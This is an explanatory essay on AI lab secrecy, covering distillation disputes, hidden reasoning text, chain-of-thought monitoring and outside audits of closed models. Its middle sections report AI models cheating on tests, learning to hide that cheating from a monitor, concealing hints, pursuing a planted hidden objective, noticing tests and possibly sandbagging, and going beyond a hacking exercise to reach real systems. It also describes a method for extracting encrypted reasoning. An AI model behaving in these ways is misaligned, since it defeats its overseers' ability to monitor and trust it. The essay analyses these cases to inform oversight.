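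This is a reason for secrecy only if the lab would use its lead to be careful. A company that hides its methods to sell a better product sooner can't use this argument. Bostrom also saw a benefit in close competition, because it makes a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI. Preventing such a monopoly was one of Musk's stated reasons for founding OpenAI. Bostrom favoured partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.

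### Learning from a rival's outputs

Competitors can learn something from every answer a company's model gives, even if the company keeps its weights and methods private. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on text from another, the teacher. The student learns to predict the teacher's next word instead of a person's, and gradually comes to answer like the teacher.

Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when competitors distil those models. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China,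 so the labs allegedly went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Two of the labs wanted Claude's reasoning as well as its answers. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning text. A student model trained only on the answer to a hard mathematics problem has a few digits to learn from, while the working may run to thousands of words and includes the dead ends and how to back out of them.

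Anthropic attributed the campaigns by matching internet addresses, payment methods and account data, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Outsiders cannot examine most of that evidence. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much the student models improved, although Anthropic argues that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends in significant part on American models. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

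Like Anthropic, OpenAI has complained. Just Security reports that the company told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusations in a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Using false accounts to evade a ban is dishonest whatever the purpose. It is less clear whether learning from text written by another company's model is wrong, and AI labs are in an awkward position to argue that it is. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that AI companies have faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. Anyone who thinks a lab may learn from a novelist's writing without permission needs to explain why a rival may not learn from the output of the lab's model.

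### The July 2026 letter

The dispute became political in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, published a letter on 24 July urging Washington not to restrict open weights. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

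The signatories of the letter, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argue that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also defend distillation as a widely used technique. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) calls this defense the only surprising part of the letter. The signatories accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but want specific legal and commercial remedies instead of broad restrictions on distillation.

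OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described them as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had joined, but Anthropic had not. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business.

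Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition, customer control and targeted remedies for distillation. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He wanted tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

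Every side had money at stake. The table draws on Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) and the Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*.

| Company | Position | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed at launch | More buyers for its chips, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to depend on it less |
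| Meta | Signed at launch | Free models that undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business |
| Replit, which builds products on other companies' models | Signed | Cheaper models that it can adapt |
| OpenAI | Signed within days | Possibly a government less inclined to decide which models a company may offer |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Rules on chips, testing and distillation that favour companies with plenty of computing power |

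OpenAI signed partly against its own interest, because cheap open models threaten its sales. Forlini suggests that it feared government interference more than lost sales, because officials had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market in June. The explanation for Meta fits its Llama models better than Muse Spark, which is closed.

By signing the letter, OpenAI and Google endorsed the statement that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", so they will find it harder to argue that outsiders don't need to examine those models. The letter did not commit any company to publishing weights, which left them free to praise open models while keeping their own best ones closed.

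### Excuse or explanation

Competition usually explains why a lab breaks a promise of openness but doesn't excuse it, because the lab could still keep the promise, even if doing so has become expensive. The lab is like a builder who promises to finish a house by June and then takes a better-paid job. The builder would have an excuse if a flood had washed away the road to the site.

Competition was also foreseeable. OpenAI's founders knew in 2015 that large companies were working on AI, and they presented not needing to earn a return as an advantage of their non-profit. Neither their early statements nor the 2018 Charter made an explicit exception for commercial harm.

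OpenAI's best defence is that its promises came into conflict. It could argue that training turned out to cost far more than a charity could raise, and that giving away its methods would have left it without the money to build AI that benefits everyone. On this view, it gave up its promise to publish in order to keep a more important promise to share the benefits. This could justify withholding a detail, but only for as long as publishing it would substantially reduce OpenAI's income. A rival would gain little today from learning how many weights GPT-4 had in 2023. The defence also depends on OpenAI sharing the benefits, which is the hardest of its promises to check.

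A lab can also openly change a promise before it stops keeping it. According to Altman, OpenAI did this when it amended its certificate in 2022, but people who had already donated did not get a choice.

Anthropic never promised to publish its training methods, so none of this applies to them. Competition also doesn't always favour secrecy, since some companies that sell mainly to businesses score high for transparency.

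### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

Until 2024, disputes about secrecy were mostly about how labs had built their models. In September of that year, OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and chose not to show users that reasoning.

Reasoning text is an output, not part of a model's internals. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, explains that the model writes it the same way it writes an answer. The surrounding software detects a marker at the beginning and sends what follows to a separate stream, which the company can show, summarise or discard. A company can therefore reveal the reasoning without publishing any of the model's weights.

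The reasoning greatly improved o1's performance. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it decided to hide the reasoning text after weighing several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. It admitted that the decision had disadvantages, and offered users a model-written summary.

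User experience is a reasonable but weak justification for hiding reasoning text. Ronacher finds that the reasoning of open-weight models can be long and confusing, which is a good reason to hide it by default but not to refuse someone who asks for it. OpenAI did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage, but Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other developers to train their models on the text.

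The least obvious argument for hiding reasoning text concerns monitoring. OpenAI wanted to read o1's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to manipulate the user. It believed this would work only if it did not train the model to make the reasoning look acceptable. Without that training, the reasoning may contain offensive or embarrassing passages, which OpenAI did not want to show customers.

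OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment that supports the middle step. Researchers trained a model on programming tasks in which it had to make automatic tests pass. It sometimes cheated, for example by adding code that skipped every test, and often wrote in its reasoning that it would do so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". The researchers used GPT-4o to monitor the model, and it caught far more of the cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions.

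The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor objected to its reasoning. In simplified form, the model was now training to maximise

reward = score on the task − *k* × *f*

where *f* is 1 if the monitor flags the reasoning and 0 if it does not, and *k* is the size of the penalty. There are two ways to avoid the penalty. The model can stop cheating, or it can cheat without writing about it, and the formula rewards both. The penalised model did cheat less often than before, but the monitor could detect almost none of the cheating that remained.

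So OpenAI had good grounds for not training the reasoning text, but they do not fully justify hiding it, because a company can leave the text untrained and still let people read it. DeepSeek showed users the full reasoning of its R1 model. OpenAI provides the raw text with its open-weight gpt-oss models, although its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that its hosted models "will not offer this feature for the time being". Secrecy does reduce the temptation to train the text. If a newspaper printed an ugly passage from ChatGPT's reasoning, OpenAI would come under pressure to train such passages away, and the monitor would become less useful.

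That is a real benefit, but the public gets it only if the company monitors the text and acts on what it finds. In 2024 OpenAI mentioned only the "option" of doing so. Hiding the text also means that only OpenAI can monitor it.

### What users can see now

The large closed labs have settled on similar policies.

| Developer | What a user or programmer can see |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (hosted models) | A summary, if the programmer asks for one. Some models require the organisation to verify its identity first. |
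| Anthropic | A summary or nothing. Recent models send programmers nothing unless they ask for the summary. |
| Google | Summaries, according to its 2025 documentation for Gemini 2.5 |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and other developers of open-weight reasoning models | The full text, which anyone running the model can read |

AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw text and that a different model processes the summary. Claude may refuse if a programmer instead asks it to write out its reasoning in the answer.

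Anthropic has also had to stop people from extracting the text. With each new request, a programmer's software sends back the earlier messages in the conversation, including Claude's reasoning in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers changed the messages that came before the encrypted reasoning, and could then get Claude to decrypt and print it. Anthropic now checks for such changes and rejects any request that contains them. The check covers every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several other models.

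These measures also burden honest customers. Many programs save money by shortening the early part of a long conversation, and doing so now triggers the same error. Programmers can tell Anthropic to drop the old reasoning instead, but Anthropic warns that Claude may then write considerably more text, which they pay for. The effort and inconvenience suggest that the fear of distillation is sincere. Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that a distilled model may acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

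### The case for seeing the text

Customers pay for the reasoning whether or not they can read it. In an example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a reply uses 1,186 tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. The customer would see about 14% of the tokens they were billed for, and could not count the rest to check the charge.

Many programmers care less about the money than about not knowing what went wrong. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called the policy a big step backwards because it hid how the model had handled a complex prompt. If a company uses a model to sort insurance claims and the model rejects a valid one, the reasoning might show that the model misread a date, which the company can fix by changing the format. A summary might include only the model's conclusion that the claim fell outside the policy period.

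*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* extends the argument to people who need to check a model after its release. It proposes different levels of access, with full reasoning for businesses that use AI in critical work, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and auditable records for regulators. It also objects that nobody outside the labs has a tool for checking whether a summary matches the original reasoning. The essay praised Anthropic for showing the full text, which Anthropic did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not for later models.

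OpenAI's own research supports these critics. Its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of whether a monitor can detect behavior such as bias, cheating or the use of a hint. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Researchers who asked a model follow-up questions about its conduct also learned more from its new reasoning than from its new answers. OpenAI's customers see only answers. OpenAI could compare its models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking because their developers had made the full reasoning available. Those developers could not run the same comparison on OpenAI's hosted models.

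### Does the text reflect the computation?

All these arguments assume that the reasoning text plays some part in how the model reaches its answer. There is good reason to think it does, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. An explanation a model gives after answering, like Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59, does not influence that answer. But the model also computes a great deal in its activations between words, and it need not write any of that down.

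In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning text mentions what influenced their answers. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions twice, once as written and once with a hint about the answer. The six kinds of hint included one that attributed an answer to a Stanford professor and one that presented it as information the model had obtained without authorisation. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. On average, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%.

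The researchers also trained models in situations where choosing a wrong, hinted answer earned a reward. The models learned to exploit this on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six situations they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, a model openly stated its plans to cheat, probably because the tasks differed. Getting around a set of software tests takes several steps, which the model has to work out somewhere, while copying a hinted letter takes none. Reasoning text may therefore reveal complicated misconduct better than simple bias.

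In a later study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined how much of the influence shows in the answer that users see. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with misleading hints, again of six kinds. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

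| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B but in 93.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, none of whose 819 answers contained a hint-related word. Answers usually disclosed that the model had followed a professor's hint, but they were much less likely to disclose that it had used a leaked answer.

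These figures probably make reasoning text look more reliable than it is. A word search can show that the model mentioned something, but not that it admitted relying on it, and words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" also occur in ordinary reasoning. Young counted any wrong answer that matched the hint as a case of influence, without requiring the model to answer differently when there was no hint. A model that guessed at random among three wrong options would match the hint a third of the time. Young's 87.8% for mentions in the reasoning therefore does not refute Chen and colleagues' much lower rates. Young also cites a companion study in which the measured rate varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on how the text was judged.

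In both studies, the researchers had planted the hints themselves, so they knew what to look for. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance what might influence an answer, and reasoning that doesn't mention a bias is weak evidence that there was none. OpenAI calls most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Its monitors did badly on one test of detecting when a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, which is among the faults users would most like to detect.

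### What publication would reveal

If OpenAI or Anthropic showed the full text, a customer could find the step where a calculation went wrong, see whether the text mentions a problem that the answer omits, and check the summary against the original. Researchers could repeat Young's study on closed models. Sometimes a reader would find an explicit plan to cheat. The text would be useful in these ways even if it were an incomplete account of the computation.

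The reasoning text would not show which activations produced a word, so researchers would still need the weights to trace circuits. It also would not show what the model was trained on or why its developer trained it that way. Readers could also be falsely reassured by reasoning that sounds careful. Young mentions research suggesting that models sometimes settle on an answer early and keep writing as if they were still deciding.

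Hiding reasoning text does not break any of the labs' published promises of openness, because no lab promised to show it. It makes their models less transparent, though, and the commercial reason justifies hiding the text from some readers much more than from others. A distiller needs a very large number of examples, over 13 million exchanges in MiniMax's case, while a customer with a disputed insurance claim needs the reasoning behind only one answer. A lab could give verified customers the full reasoning behind particular answers without revealing much to its competitors.

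Limiting how many full reasoning texts each account can see would not be enough by itself. At 100 texts a month per account, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found could have collected 2.4 million a month. The lab would also have to know who its customers were. OpenAI already asks some organisations to verify their identity before showing them even a summary of the reasoning.

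## Can outsiders check a closed model without its internals being published?

Showing reasoning text only to verified customers is a small version of a broader compromise, in which a lab keeps its model closed, lets a few outsiders examine it closely, and relies on them to tell the public what they find. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but won't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore given "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and METR will publish its conclusions.

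How far this can replace publication depends on what the auditors see, how free they are to criticise, and how much they may repeat.

### What each level of access allows

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) classified audits by the access the developer gives the auditor. Most audits of leading models at the time were black-box, meaning the auditor could only send requests to the model and read its outputs.

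| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Replies to any request | That the model can do something, or misbehaves in a particular case | Whether it misbehaves in cases nobody tried |
| Partial (grey-box) | Some inner information as well, such as word probabilities | How strongly the model favoured one answer over another | How it arrived at those probabilities |
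| Weights and activations (white-box) | Permission to trace, alter and retrain the model | Whether hidden abilities or behaviour emerge under much harder tests | Whatever current interpretability methods miss |
| Training data and internal records ("outside-the-box") | Data, code, internal test results, incident logs, staff | How the developer made the model, and whether it followed its own procedures | Whether the records are complete |

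An auditor can have one kind of access without the others. For instance, METR's team at Anthropic can read internal records but may not see the model's architecture.

Testers can prove that a model has a fault from its outputs alone, without access to its weights. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats output tests as the minimum for an informative audit because they work on any kind of model and show how the actual system behaves.

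Outputs are much weaker evidence that a fault does not exist. If a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent test requests all come back clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault appears once in 10,000 requests, an auditor must run about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A service that handles 10 million requests a day would produce the same fault about 1,000 times a day. This calculation assumes that the model treats test requests like real ones, which is becoming harder to defend. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. Anthropic also warned that a model could deliberately underperform. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs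 of test awareness than in the previous model.

Access to a model's reasoning text helps outsiders check it. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, OpenAI let it use the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of that text detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether anything could have made the results misleading. METR could not verify the answers, but lying in answer to a specific question is riskier for a company than staying silent.

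White-box access lets auditors run more demanding tests. With the weights, an auditor can use gradients, the same calculations that guide training, to find the change in wording that pushes the model most strongly towards a harmful answer. Otherwise, the auditor has to search by trial and error. White-box access can also include permission to retrain a copy. If the model has a dangerous skill that ordinary tests don't reveal, a little training on the task should bring it out much faster than the model could have learned it from scratch.

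Labs worry that each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft, but Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need a copy. A lab can run the auditor's programs on its own computers and return the results, or have the auditor work in a secure room, with legal penalties for leaks. Incidents at METR, an auditor, support these precautions. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data in May. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

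Some of the most useful evidence is in a company's files. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and then found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found this incident itself, but it might have taken longer to do so if it had not been preparing files for an outsider to read. Publishing Claude's weights would not have revealed the incident, because weights contain no log of what a model has done.

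### The hidden-objective experiment

Anthropic has also tested auditors on a model with a deliberately planted fault, which Samuel Marks and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers wrote fake documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on the documents, then trained it to exploit most of these quirks and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited quirks it had only read about, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

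Four teams had three days to investigate a model without knowing its hidden objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model requests and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it comes from only four teams. If exactly one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, such as skill or luck, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. Every successful team had both the weights and the data, so the experiment also can't show how much each helped. The data may have made the task unusually easy, because the researchers had put documents describing the quirks into it, and there might be no such documents for a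 fault that arises by accident.

The fourth team's failure also doesn't prove that outputs could never have been enough. Marks and colleagues later found that the model would reveal its aim when they had it write the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's. Doing this requires an interface that allows it, but not access to the weights. The experiment is better evidence that a skilled team with deep access can find a planted fault in three days, which nobody had shown before. It doesn't show how often such a team would miss a subtler fault or raise a false alarm about a sound model.

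### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Auditors of a real model have no planted answer to check their findings against. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could conceal, that the faults it knew about would probably do little harm, and that a severe hidden fault affecting everything a model did was very unlikely. It also relied on monitoring and other safeguards to limit the damage from faults that appear only in some situations. According to the Japanese trade publication ITmedia, the report assesses both Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally. The public could not run even a black-box test on the unreleased model.

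METR's review of the argument came out on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight. The only company material they read was Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but not the underlying evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

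METR's best guess was that Anthropic had correctly judged the risk of catastrophe from its models to be low as of July. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and that reason gets weaker as new models become more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

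A rough calculation shows why that last doubt matters. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that Anthropic's methods would return a verdict of "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low, and 70% of the time if it were high. After a verdict of "low", the odds become

4 × (0.95 / 0.70) ≈ 5.4

That is about 84%, so 186 pages of assessment would have raised the reader's confidence by four percentage points. These percentages are invented, and METR gave none, but a favorable result is weaker evidence when the method is less able to produce an unfavorable one.

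The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of everything published would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way to notice. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave the examples out, because an attacker or a misbehaving model could use a description of the gaps in a monitoring system to get through them. But it could still have stated plainly what the examples implied.

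A second comparison of the public and private versions had a similar result. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement wasn't false, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But as METR suggested, "roughly two" would have been more informative, and nobody could have suggested it without access to the private version.

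### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts have called a threat to independence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Money is less of a threat to METR's independence than one might expect. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies have given it free use of their models, which it also needs for its own research. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

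In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties. A further objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

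The objection about power seems to me the one that money and good character cannot fix. METR's record is evidence against it, because METR has not behaved like an evaluator controlled by the labs.

In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about an earlier set of models. METR then updated the review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. This is good evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic and be invited back, but a less well-known evaluator with fewer donors might not risk criticising a lab.

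Another weakness is the small number of auditors. METR has six people inside Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. When Anthropic searched for further hacking incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, and an automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million for closer review. That would be more than 1.5 million each for six people. Anthropic used Claude to read them, and auditors will have to rely on AI too. If they use the model they are auditing, they need another way to check that it isn't missing its own faults.

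### What the auditor may publish

The terms have varied a good deal, even within a few months of 2026.

| Review | What the evaluators saw | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring system, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Redact, without the evaluators being free to disclose the redactions |
| Anthropic's misalignment argument, October | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact |
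| AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research, August to October | Extensive internal data, and staff interviews | Redact, but METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, since October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not architecture, customer data or legally privileged material | Make narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review the system. They found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified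 the fixes. The review probably made OpenAI's systems safer, but it did much less to help outsiders judge how safe they now are.

Giving outside reviewers deeper access doesn't necessarily give the public more information. For the study of research speed, Anthropic gave METR internal data that no outsider had seen before, then redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative. According to a German translation of METR's statement in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.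 Readers cannot work through the evidence themselves, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

The ban on seeing the architecture could also matter for safety. Much current monitoring depends on reading a model's reasoning text, so it would catch less if a lab built a model that did more of its reasoning in activations and wrote less of it down. An auditor who knew the design could report this. The lab could also disclose whether its model works this way without handing over the full design.

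### Proposals to make audits compulsory

So far these arrangements depend mostly on the labs' consent. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge leaves them largely free to choose the terms. The European Commission has firmer powers, since the AI Act lets it demand access to a model to evaluate it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy research lead Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a common scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest of its four levels is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Such a scale would keep a company from using the same label for a week of black-box tests and a year of embedded work. METR's proposals, published the day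 before Anthropic's announcement, are more modest. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

Amodei went further in November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading labs, along with government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain.

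The charge could be right in two ways. First, compulsory audits might burden small rivals more than Anthropic. A $20 million audit would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one earning $100 million. Lawmakers can largely avoid this by exempting smaller companies, as California does with its heaviest duties. Second, the labs might go on choosing their own examiners under the new law, which would make a private arrangement look like public oversight. This concern is harder to dismiss, and the remedy is for a public body to appoint the auditors and set their terms.

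Anthropic has a commercial interest, so the details of its plan deserve close reading, but that interest isn't evidence that audits don't work. A government able to stop a lab's training could also stop Anthropic's.

### Auditors and promises to the public

A restaurant that promises diners a look into its kitchen doesn't keep that promise by admitting only a health inspector, even a thorough one. But if it promised only that the kitchen was clean, the inspector's report would be better evidence than a diner's glance through the door.

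Musk promised to release Grok 3, and OpenAI's early statements promised to share its research. An audit cannot fulfil these promises, because it does not give the weights or papers to the people who were promised them. METR working inside Anthropic does not help a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment on an old version of a model.

An auditor can help a lab keep a promise to account for its conduct, provided the findings reach the people to whom the lab made the promise. In 2024, Anthropic committed to release key information about how it evaluates its models, leaving out sensitive details. It is debatable whether the monitoring examples in its risk report were key information or sensitive details, and the public knows of this question only because METR had read both versions of the report.
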